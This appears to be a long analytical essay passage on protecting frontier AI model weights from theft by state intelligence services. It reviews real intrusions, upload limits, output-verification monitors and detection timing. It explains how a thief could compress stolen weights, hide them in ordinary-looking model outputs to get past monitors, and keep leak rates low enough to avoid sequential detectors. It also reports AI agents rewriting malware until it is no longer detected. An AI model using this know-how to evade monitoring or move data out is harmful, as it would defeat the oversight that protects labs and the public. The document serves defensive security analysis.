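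When uncertainty about the costs is moderate, a defender who has only one chance to invest should buy 12 defences, while one who can add more later should start with nine. The second defender suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but earns a return of 53% on security spending instead of 31%. When uncertainty is high, the defender with one chance buys nothing, while the other still starts with seven defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to leave known weaknesses open until somebody attacks them.

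That conclusion does not carry over well to model weights. In the example, each attack costs the defender 2.5% of the asset's value, so the defender can absorb the loss and learn from it. The first successful theft of a set of weights gives the thief everything, and the lab may never find out that it happened. A thief also stands to gain much more from weights. If the gain in the example were $1 million, all 25 attacks would be profitable, and a defender who blocked 24 of them would still lose the asset.

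A lab can find its weakest link more cheaply by hiring a red team or studying break-ins at other companies. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the same model so that the defender also spends money before the system goes into use, to reduce uncertainty about its flaws and raise the attacker's costs. Red-teaming is one of the quick measures, and on this view a lab should use its results to help decide which of the others to take first.

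Another problem, which Varian models, is that the weakest link may belong to somebody else. Where safety depends on the least careful party, the party with the least to gain for its effort sets the level for everyone, and adding parties makes the system less reliable. A lab has many suppliers, and most would lose little if a state stole the lab's weights. Intruders got into Fireworks AI the second time through a cloud provider.

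Varian finds that making a party pay for any failure is not enough in general to fix this. The parties need a set standard of care, with liability for those who fall below it. RAND's SL3 benchmark similarly requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the lab. A lab can write that into its contracts within months, but finding out whether the suppliers comply would probably take much longer.

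### How two state services got in

The second premise is that a top service can use any route. This doesn't mean that such services normally use exotic methods, and two of the best-documented recent intrusions suggest that they often use simple ones.

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. From late November 2023, it read the emails of some of Microsoft's senior leaders and its security and legal staff. According to Microsoft (2024), the group was at first looking for information about itself and did not exploit any flaw in Microsoft's products.

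Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the attack worked. The hackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid a lockout, and sent the attempts through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary traffic. One password worked, on an old test account that did not require a second login step. The hackers then took over an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to give their own applications access to staff mailboxes.

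Basic measures would have blocked this attack at more than one point. With a second login step, the guessed password alone would not have been enough to log in. Microsoft could also have deleted the old account or removed the test application's privileges. Microsoft says its rules would require the second step if the same team set up the system today.

The company already knew about two-step login, and sells it, but had not applied it to every account. A quick measure like this leaves a gap wherever staff forget to apply it. A company that protects 99.9% of 100,000 accounts still has 100 unprotected ones, and a patient attacker needs only one of them.

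It is much less clear that basic measures would have kept the SVR out altogether. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack* notes that the American government also blames the group for the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. In Nevo's account, the attackers took control of the update system at SolarWinds, a software company. About 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor with their updates, and the attackers then picked more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for further spying. A second login step would not have stopped those organisations from installing the update. The SVR can tamper with a supplier's software, though in 2023 it only needed to guess a password.

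The other case is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into telecommunications companies. In August 2025, American and allied agencies published *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, an advisory about a set of hackers that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The agencies had not seen these hackers use zero-days, according to TechNadu's *CISA Warns of Global Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage Campaign*. They got in through publicly known flaws that their victims had not patched. A Singaporean government advisory, IMDA's *Salt Typhoon operation network device exploitation*, also lists known flaws as Salt Typhoon's way in, including a 2018 flaw in Cisco network equipment.

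Investigators disagree about how important those flaws were. Recorded Future (2025) saw the group attack unpatched Cisco devices, mostly at telecommunications providers, in December 2024 and January 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco's researchers could not confirm this. They found one incident that involved the 2018 flaw, and in all the others they investigated, the hackers had logged in with valid credentials. Nobody has established how the hackers got those credentials. Cisco makes the equipment, so it has an interest in blaming stolen logins, but both accounts describe methods far less advanced than a top intelligence service could use.

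Installing updates promptly would have closed the known flaws. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, a company has seven days to install critical updates on its production systems. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromising Global Networks* found that 58% of the devices Tenable scanned were still vulnerable to the 2018 flaw. Updates would not have stopped a hacker with a valid login, though physical security keys might have.

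Neither measure would have dealt with everything the hackers did after getting in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that they often altered routers to keep their access and moved between companies through trusted connections. Installing the missing update may therefore not remove an intruder who is already inside, and a company with perfect updates may still be breached through a careless partner.

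The two cases partly support the weakest-link argument, because the services took the easiest way in. They also show that basic measures would block methods that elite services use. They cannot show how often a service gives up when the easy routes are closed, and they may overstate how much these services rely on simple methods, since investigators are less likely to discover more sophisticated break-ins. The targets were also emails and telephone networks, and a lab's weight servers should be harder to reach. Outsiders do not know whether either state treated its operation as a top priority. If these were standard operations, they are better evidence of how well quick measures work against OC4 than against OC5.

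### Defences that several routes share

Some quick measures apply to several routes at once, which weakens the third premise, that quick measures close only some routes. A hacker who has taken over an employee's computer has the same access as the employee. If the employee can't copy the weights, the hacker can't do so just by using that access, and neither can a spy who bribes the employee. Such measures could bring a lab closer to halving every risk in the earlier table, instead of nearly closing one route.

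Access limits are the clearest case. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a cap on output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. If a foreign service has a 1% chance each year of recruiting any given person who can copy the weights, its chance of recruiting at least one that year is 63% with 100 such people and 18% with 20. If copying also needs a second person's approval, the service has to recruit two of the 20, and the chance falls to about 2%. A service that deliberately went after a second person would have a better chance than this, but it would have to approach more people, any of whom might report it.

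Recruiting employees is a serious threat from attackers at every level. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber routes as highly feasible from OC1 to OC5. Their ratings concern research know-how, which an employee can pass on in conversation, so access limits should protect weights better than they protect know-how.

The shared defences also have weaknesses. A narrow software interface is itself software, so an intelligence service with a suitable zero-day may be able to get around it. The stronger versions rely on hardware that labs do not yet have. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's needs by importance, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It places confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights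 eighth.

RAND normally advises a company to get one security level working well before spending heavily on the next. But if the company needs several levels within a few years, it should start on the slowest measures while still putting the quick ones in place. A lab that expects a top-tier state attacker to switch routes is in that position, because the routes that stay open longest need slow measures to close them.

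## Slowing the copying of the weights

Hackers have many ways to get into a lab's network but fewer ways to get terabytes of data out of it. A hacker who breaks in with a zero-day, a stolen password or a tampered software update still has to send the weights over the lab's network connections. If those connections are slow enough, the theft could take months or years.

Slowing the connections is practical because weights are very large and hardly anyone needs to read them. Customers and most staff need only the model's answers, which are much smaller. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument about size in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), contrasting weights with emails and source code. He proposed limiting uploads from the model's servers to roughly what customers need.

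### Brundage's case against "security doomers"

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, makes a broader case for optimism for the same reason. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he half-jokingly uses "security doomer" to mean anyone who thinks that labs cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

He concedes to the pessimists that halving the pace of research would be untenable for a company only months ahead of its rivals, and that requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many foreign researchers on whom American labs depend. He suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because employees can easily pass them on. He also accepts that confidential computing is not ready for the largest models.

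He thinks the weights are a more realistic target, for these reasons:

1. A leading model's weights take up at least a few terabytes.
2. Engineers can build computers and cables with "speed limits".
3. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even among a lab's own researchers.
4. A lab could therefore let people use a model in many ways while making it very hard to take the weights out of the data centre.

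Brundage says he has not seen an argument that this is impossible. He compares weights to the private keys that secure websites depend on. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a key can stay inside one small device in a vault, while a model's weights have to be in the memory of many chips whenever anyone uses the model.

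His picture of success also relies heavily on slow measures, including special hardware at both ends of every cable and chips that would protect the weights even from someone holding the chips. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing them. His case is a good reason to invest in weight security, but it does not show that a lab could stop a state within a year.

### How long the copying takes

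The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by how fast they can leave:

copying time = size ÷ (compression factor × unnoticed rate)

The time needed to steal the weights depends on their size, how much the thief can compress them first, and how fast the thief can send data without hitting a limit or setting off an alarm. For example, sending 2 TB at 100 kB per second takes about 231 days. If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, it takes about 14.5 days.

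| Unnoticed rate | Time to copy 2 TB | Time with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 33 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 MB per second | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 14.5 days |
| 3.2 kB per second | 20 years | 15 months |

A lab with a popular product cannot set a very low limit on outgoing data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kB. With 100 million users, that comes to 3 TB a day, about the size of the model itself. A reply in the online discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* acknowledges that the total outflow and the weights are probably of comparable size, and calls this a core assumption of the method.

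A thief could not normally use all of that traffic. If the lab checks that everything leaving its servers looks like ordinary output, the thief has to hide the weights inside responses to accounts he controls. Brown and colleagues assume at most 200,000 such accounts, with up to a tenth of each response carrying hidden data. The table applies those limits to their example, a 3.6 TB model.

| What an average user receives each day | Time to copy the model | Time with 16-fold compression |
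|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | About a year |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 9 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

Images and sound are so much larger than text that sending them removes most of the defender's advantage. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the ones that send finished images and audio to users. The servers that hold the language model's weights would then need only a slow connection.

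### Compressing weights in order to steal them

Labs already compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. These compressed models have to stay fast, but a thief can compress the weights much more heavily by accepting a copy that is useless until somebody spends time and money repairing it.

Brown and colleagues designed a method that a thief could use to compress weights before copying them out. It splits each layer's weights into small groups, sorts similar groups into clusters, and stores only a cluster number for each group, along with a shared table of typical values. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. Afterward, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the table and trains the model a little more to repair the damage from compression.

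They tested the method on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
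| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 16-fold compression comes from compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold. That model's score fell by only 1.6 points. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the model's ability came from the compressed weights.

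The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one. A state could do far more repair training than either model received, since a billion tokens was only about 0.01% of the smaller model's original training data.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, because the rebuilt weights were numerically close to the originals. They did not test whether the rebuilt model still worked, so this figure is speculative. Even 16-fold is a guess for a frontier model, which is far larger than anything they tested on MMLU. The 16-fold figure also assumes that the lab stores 16 bits per weight. If a 2 TB file already holds 4-bit weights, compressing it 16-fold would leave a quarter of a bit per weight, less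 than half the lowest level in the table.

RAND had already advised labs to leave a large margin for this by assuming that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight and treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. One reason is that many models consist of partly separate sub-networks, so a thief with a quarter of the weights might still get dangerous abilities.

A lab could also try to make the weights harder to compress or use. Brown and colleagues tested three defences:

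- They trained a model so that its weights were less alike, which made it 3 to 10% harder to compress. At best, this would turn 14.5 days of copying into 16.
- They looked at changing the weights regularly in a way that leaves the model's answers the same, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. A thief can largely undo this with standard mathematics. They recovered a useful layer cheaply, but relearning a whole model was much harder.
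- They hid a watermark in the weights, recording where and when the lab had stored that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

Watermarking the weights is attractive because it is cheap and fairly robust, but it does not slow a theft. A lab can read the watermark only if it obtains the stolen copy, which a spy service has strong reason to hide.

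### Limits in software and limits in hardware

For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests capping total output at about 1% of the weights' size per year. Its examples include a server that returns at most 400 kB an hour, and a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts.

The quota is a much weaker limit if an intruder gets into many accounts. An intruder with one account would need 83 years to copy a 1 TB model. With all 50 accounts, it would take 20 months, or about five weeks if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

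A lab can set limits like these with software it already has, so they count as quick measures. But an intruder who fully controls the machine enforcing the limit may be able to switch it off. Putting the limit on a separate gateway is worth doing because it forces the intruder to break into a second machine. A state with a large stock of zero-days may still manage that, and Chinese state hackers have often altered routers in their attacks on telecommunications companies.

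At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables that cannot carry much data, whatever commands the software sends. The limit covers every connection between the weights and the outside world. RAND's example limit is 5% of the weights' size per year, which for a 2 TB model is the 3.2 kB per second in the first table.

Such a cable can be ordinary, but rearranging a data centre so that nothing bypasses it is slow. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet its SL4 rules for storing weights, so a lab that rents its computers might have to move its weights elsewhere.

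Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the physical limit in their SL5 draft depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the network, and that a lab would otherwise need different controls. Their network has no public users, which helps keep the outputs small. They also suggest ways to send less, such as deleting the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves. A powerful model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside could carry it out.

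RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and could be imposed without much inconvenience to legitimate users. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

People may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A limit of 3.2 kB per second would allow a site to send ten pages a day to about 9,000 people. That might be enough for a model that only a lab's own staff use, but it would be far too low for a chatbot with 100 million users. Compressing the text before sending it would help, but not nearly enough to serve that many people.

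### Checking outputs for hidden data

A lab that has to send out a lot of text can still check that the text is what its model would have written. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, designed to detect an intruder who controls the model's servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

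A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one using a random number. A starting number called a seed determines those random numbers, so running the model again with the same seed should produce nearly the same text. If an intruder hides data in the text by choosing different words, those words won't match the rerun.

The system has three steps:

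1. A gateway records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of them. It can process a whole answer at once, which is much cheaper than writing it again.
3. The server scores how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token, and the security team investigates suspicious ones.

The match is never perfect, because chips add numbers in varying orders and small rounding differences sometimes change a word. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, these differences left the next token uncertain about 2% of the time. An intruder can hide data in those uncertain tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that less than 0.5% of the output's information could carry hidden data, while the system flagged fewer than 1% of honest tokens. For a 1 TB model with 1 TB of traffic a day, that limit would lengthen the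 theft from about one day to more than 200.

This estimate does not allow for compression, and compressing the weights 16-fold would cut 200 days to 12.5. But it also assumes that the thief can collect hidden data from all of the lab's traffic and use every available choice of token, so a real thief would probably be much slower.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a lab should turn suspicious tokens into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token in the most dangerous category. They simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models. Against an intruder who did not know the seed, the rule missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. It missed the attacks because the intruder chose only fairly likely tokens, and it raised false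 alarms because rounding errors in honest streams occasionally produced an unlikely one.

Their replacement test adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught all of those attacks, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch because he can limit his changes to words where two choices are almost tied. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test never caught this attack within 250 answers, even when the attack leaked 0.03 bits per token.

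At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 2 TB model would take more than 500 trillion tokens. If 200,000 accounts each received ten pages a day, the theft would take over 1,000 years, or about 68 years with 16-fold compression. However, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that the same leak could carry small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, and it could be very valuable to a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

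Output checking runs on ordinary hardware, so a lab could plausibly introduce it within a year. Its weakness against a state is that it depends on several things being outside the intruder's control. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server has not been compromised, the records are complete, and the intruder cannot choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. A state that has already taken over the model's servers might well be able to attack the checking server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server almost entirely disconnected from other systems, which is easier than isolating the model's servers, since those have to answer customers.

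*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Adam Karvonen, 2024) proposes a simpler check that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It would catch someone sending raw weights as strings of numbers, but a skilled intruder can hide data in natural-sounding sentences.

### Ways out that avoid the network limit

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB and, at 1 GB per second, fills in about half an hour. With 16-fold compression, 2 TB of weights would take up 125 GB and fit on an ordinary USB stick. Brown and colleagues exclude insiders with USB drives from their calculations, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude both physical theft and uploads through a developer's laptop.

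Some of the remedies are quick. RAND's SL4 list includes removing USB ports or filling them with glue, which a lab could do within weeks on machines it owns. A lab could also quickly start searching people as they leave, though guards might miss something as small as a memory card.

Labs also sometimes need to move whole models, for example to a new data centre. If the network allows such transfers, an intruder may be able to hijack one and copy the weights at full speed. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive. The SL5 draft instead puts large transfers on encrypted disks, so a thief would need both the disk and its key.

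Distillation also gets around the limit, because it uses only the model's ordinary answers.

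## Whether the theft is noticed in time

A slow connection protects the weights only if somebody notices the copying and stops it before it finishes. Quick measures may help with the noticing too. An intruder who finds the easy, quiet ways blocked may have to do something noisier, such as breaking into a second machine or sending data past a limit, and this gives the lab a chance to react. The argument has four premises:

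1. Blocking quiet routes pushes the intruder onto louder ones.
2. The lab's monitoring records the louder steps.
3. Somebody reads the alarm and realises what it means.
4. The lab cuts the intruder off before the copy is complete.

All four conditions have to hold in the same intrusion. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held (an invented figure), the lab would stop the theft only 24% of the time.

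Most of the detection measures RAND asks for are quick to put in place. Its SL2 and SL3 benchmarks include the logging described earlier, security staff on call at all times, frequent checks for intruders already inside, and staff with experience of state hackers. A lab could buy or hire nearly all of this within a year. Hardware that stops an intruder from altering the logs comes only at SL4.

### Why late discovery is worth less for weights

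Most of the well-documented cases involve spies reading email, who want future messages as well as past ones. A ministry that finds such a spy after 200 days has lost 200 days of mail but still protects everything it writes afterwards. If a thief can copy a whole model in 15 days, finding him on day 200 is too late to prevent any of the loss.

Late discovery still has some value. The lab can close the way in before it trains its next model. Otherwise, the intruder could steal each new model too. If investigators can identify the thief, a government can respond with sanctions or criminal charges. Other labs can look for the same intruder in their own networks.

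The public can also prepare for the thief to use what was stolen. When Russian spies stole the tools that the American security company FireEye used to test its customers' defences, FireEye could not get them back, so it published more than 500 countermeasures to help others detect or block them. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), Mandia told Congress about two months later that he had seen no evidence of anybody using the tools. A lab that knew it had lost a model with strong hacking skills could do something similar, by using its own copy to find and fix the flaws that the stolen copy would find. This would take much longer than preparing FireEye's countermeasures, and it would not protect against the model's other abilities.

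### How three victims found their intruders

The SolarWinds attackers stole FireEye's tools. In late November 2020, FireEye's monitoring raised an alert because an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often register a second phone when a popular new model comes out, but FireEye's staff investigated and found that the employee had not done so.

The intruders had been in FireEye's network for "several months" by then, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*. They had been active for perhaps three hours one day and a couple of hours a week later, so there was little activity to notice. The hidden code that let them in had been spreading through SolarWinds updates since March. It stayed silent for 11 days after entering a network, then looked for security products and shut down up to 50 of them,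 according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack* (2021). Monitoring software that an intruder can switch off does not satisfy the second premise.

Finding out how the spies had got in was much harder than noticing them. Mandia testified in February 2021 that almost 100 investigators followed every other lead before they took apart the SolarWinds update, which contained 18,000 files (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022). FireEye was the first victim to report the attack publicly.

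At the same hearing Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company estimated that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the attack. That is about the size of a top-priority operation on RAND's scale. If the estimate is right, an ordinary alert exposed one of the largest operations that a state can mount. (Microsoft was itself a victim, so it had some interest in making the attackers sound formidable.)

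Blocking outbound internet connections could have stopped or exposed the hidden code, which was almost harmless until it contacted its controllers. The American tax agency ran the same software on a server with no internet connection, so the code there could not reach them. If a firewall blocks a server from contacting outside addresses, the attempt fails and leaves a record. Mandia was sceptical about firewalls because his company carried out over 600 test attacks a year and a firewall had never stopped one. But an ordinary company's firewall has to let a lot of traffic through. A server that holds weights needs to contact very few addresses, so its firewall rules can be much stricter.

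The second case is Storm-0558, a Chinese hacking group that read email at 22 organisations in 2023, including three parts of the American government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's official investigation, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), reports that the group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group forge proof that it had logged in to almost any account.

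The State Department was the first victim to notice. It had written its own rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule needed a type of log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. On 16 June 2023 the rule raised several alerts, and the department investigated even though the rule had raised false alarms before and the activity could have been normal. The group had been reading email since at least 15 May, and it took about 60,000 messages from the State Department in all.

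The response was slower than the detection. The State Department called Microsoft on 16 June, but Microsoft did not disable the stolen key until 24 June. Storm-0558 read six more of the department's accounts between 21 and 24 June, when the department already knew about the intrusion.

This case also has the best evidence that blocking an attacker's stealthy routes makes the attacker easier to detect. Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, it saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing (tricking people into giving up their logins). The group's earlier forged logins had required no contact with the victims. Microsoft also believes that an earlier disruption had forced the group to abandon its more sophisticated hidden networks, and that the replacements were easier to identify once somebody was looking.

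The stolen key is more like model weights than the emails are, because it was a file that a thief had to copy only once. Microsoft learned of the theft only because Storm-0558 used the key on other people's systems, where a customer saw the effects. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had got the key. A state that ran a stolen model on its own computers would give the lab no such clue.

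Spies used four zero-days to attack the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky found the attack, which it named Operation Triangulation, in the traffic on its own office Wi-Fi and announced it in June 2023. The oldest traces of infection dated from 2019, so the spies may have had four years to collect data. Their software could send out microphone recordings, photographs and locations, and by 2023 they had probably collected much of what they wanted. They had completely defeated the phones' defences, but the data still had to cross a network that Kaspersky could watch. Stolen weights would usually also have to cross a network that their owner could watch.

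These victims were unusually well prepared. Two of them are security vendors, and the State Department had paid for better logs and written its own detection rule. A frontier lab can afford the same preparation, but even these victims took between a month and several years to notice the intrusions, and each had lost something by then.

### Intruders who stayed for years

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, hid much better. American agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. It used stolen logins and administrators' everyday tools, so its activity looked like ordinary work.

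This is a problem for the claim that hardening makes attacks noisier. When a company gets better at spotting malware, intruders have a reason to stop using it, and they are quieter without it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes the same habit in other groups. Mandia founded Mandiant, an investigation company that Google now owns. Some of the intruders it studied stayed for more than a year, often by using valid logins instead of their own malware. They also hid in firewalls, remote-access devices and the software that runs virtual machines, where standard security products often cannot run.

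In Mandiant's cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor, intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so when they find an intruder, they cannot tell how he got in or what he took. Keeping logs longer, on a separate system, is a quick and easy measure.

Stealing weights is harder than what Volt Typhoon did, however. The American agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, so for years it had to do little more than stay connected. A thief has to send out at least a hundred gigabytes, even after heavy compression. Volt Typhoon is therefore strong evidence that a state could stay inside a lab's network for years, but weaker evidence that it could copy a model unnoticed.

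RAND states that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, but the source it cites is its 2017 study of zero-days, which measured how long software flaws stay secret rather than how long intruders go undetected. The statement may still be right, since the Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM intrusions fit it.

The best statistics available are Mandiant's yearly figures for dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. The median was 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 2015 it was 146 days, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). For espionage cases, the 2025 median was 122 days.

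The 14-day figure is a poor guide to a state's chances of going unnoticed, because many criminals want their victims to know they have been attacked. Attackers announced themselves in 14% of all cases and 44% of those involving ransomware. Victims' own staff first discovered the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives a median of 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 when an outsider told them.

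Even the 122-day median probably understates how long espionage goes unnoticed, because it excludes intrusions that were never discovered. If there were one undiscovered case for each discovered one, the true median would be about as long as the longest discovered case. On the other hand, many of Mandiant's clients have weaker monitoring than a frontier lab should have, so a lab might notice an intrusion sooner.

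### A race between copying and discovery

A simple formula shows how copying speed and detection work together. Suppose that the lab has the same chance of finding the thief on every day of the copying. Then

chance of discovery before the copy is complete = 1 − e^(−T/D)

where T is the time the copying takes, D is the average time the lab needs to discover an intruder, and e is about 2.718. If D is 200 days, the lab has about a 0.5% chance of finding the thief on any given day. The table uses three of the copying times worked out earlier for a 2 TB model.

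| Average time to discovery | Copying takes 2.3 days | Copying takes 14.5 days | Copying takes 231 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 21% | 77% | Over 99% |
| 20 days | 11% | 52% | Over 99% |
| 200 days | 1% | 7% | 69% |
| 400 days | 1% | 4% | 44% |

Under the formula's assumptions, the average is about 1.4 times the median. Mandiant's overall median of 14 days therefore corresponds to an average of about 20 days, and its espionage median of 122 days corresponds to about 176. The 200-day row is close to the typical case of discovered espionage, and the 400-day row is close to the BRICKSTORM cases.

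The chance of catching a thief in time depends only on the ratio of copying time (T) to discovery time (D), so halving D helps as much as doubling T. Improving only one of them helps little. A lab that finds intruders in 10 days, which is excellent, will usually fail to catch a thief who needs 2.3 days. If a lab slows the copying to 14.5 days but takes 200 days to find intruders, it will still fail to catch 93% of thieves in time.

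To have a 90% chance of catching the thief in time, the lab needs the copying to take about 2.3 times the average discovery time. If discovery takes 200 days on average, the copying must take 460 days. RAND's example of a hardware limit at SL4 comes close, because a thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would need about 15 months to copy them out. If discovery takes 20 days on average, 46 days of copying would be enough, and the lab could let data out ten times as fast. Good detection could therefore let a software limit, which is a quick measure, provide some of the protection of a hardware one.

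The formula leaves out several things that help the defender. An intruder usually has to explore the network before he can copy anything, and the lab might find him then. If discovery takes 200 days on average, adding 90 days of exploration to 14.5 days of copying raises the chance of finding him from 7% to 41%. Sending out data continuously is also easier to notice than visiting for a few hours a week, so the chance of detection should be higher than the dwell-time figures suggest. Output checks and decoys are meant to raise it further.

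A slow response gives the thief more time. Microsoft took eight days to disable the stolen key after the State Department's call. If a lab took that long to cut off a thief who needed 14.5 days, it would have to notice him in the first 6.5. With an average discovery time of 10 days, its chance of stopping him would be 48%, down from 77% if it cut him off as soon as it noticed him.

A lab should be able to act faster than Microsoft did, because it can disconnect its own servers. But someone has to be willing to disconnect them when the evidence is ambiguous. The alerts at FireEye and the State Department both had plausible innocent explanations, and disconnecting a popular product over a false alarm would be expensive. A lab could reduce that cost by deciding in advance that the security team may slow or cut a suspicious machine's outgoing traffic without waiting for an executive. It could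 write and test such a policy within months.

The formula also holds only if the intruder does not adapt. A patient state intelligence service can learn what sets off the alarms and avoid it, or attack the monitoring first, as the SolarWinds intruders did. The lab might then be far less likely to notice the copying on any given day than its record with other intruders suggests.

### What AI does to both sides

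Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is changing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes hacking operations that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers the most notable cases the company found, so it does not show how common such operations are.

One change is that attacks are faster. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents to go from one stolen developer's token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The group also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, over eight times the size of a 2 TB model compressed 16-fold. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but all of his attempts failed.

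AI cannot make a slow cable faster, so a rate limit still works, but AI can shorten the exploration beforehand. In the example above, an intruder who explored for 90 days had a 41% chance of being caught. If AI agents cut the 90 days to three hours, the chance falls back to about 7%, unless their speed makes them easier to notice. A lab that relies on finding intruders while they explore would then lose most of its protection.

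Attackers can now also use AI to adapt their malware to defences. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until none did. Some of the group's programs also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates. Defenders used to slow a group down by publishing a signature, a recognisable pattern in its malware, which forced the group to build new tools. Anthropic concludes that AI could now let attackers get around new signatures faster than defenders can write them.

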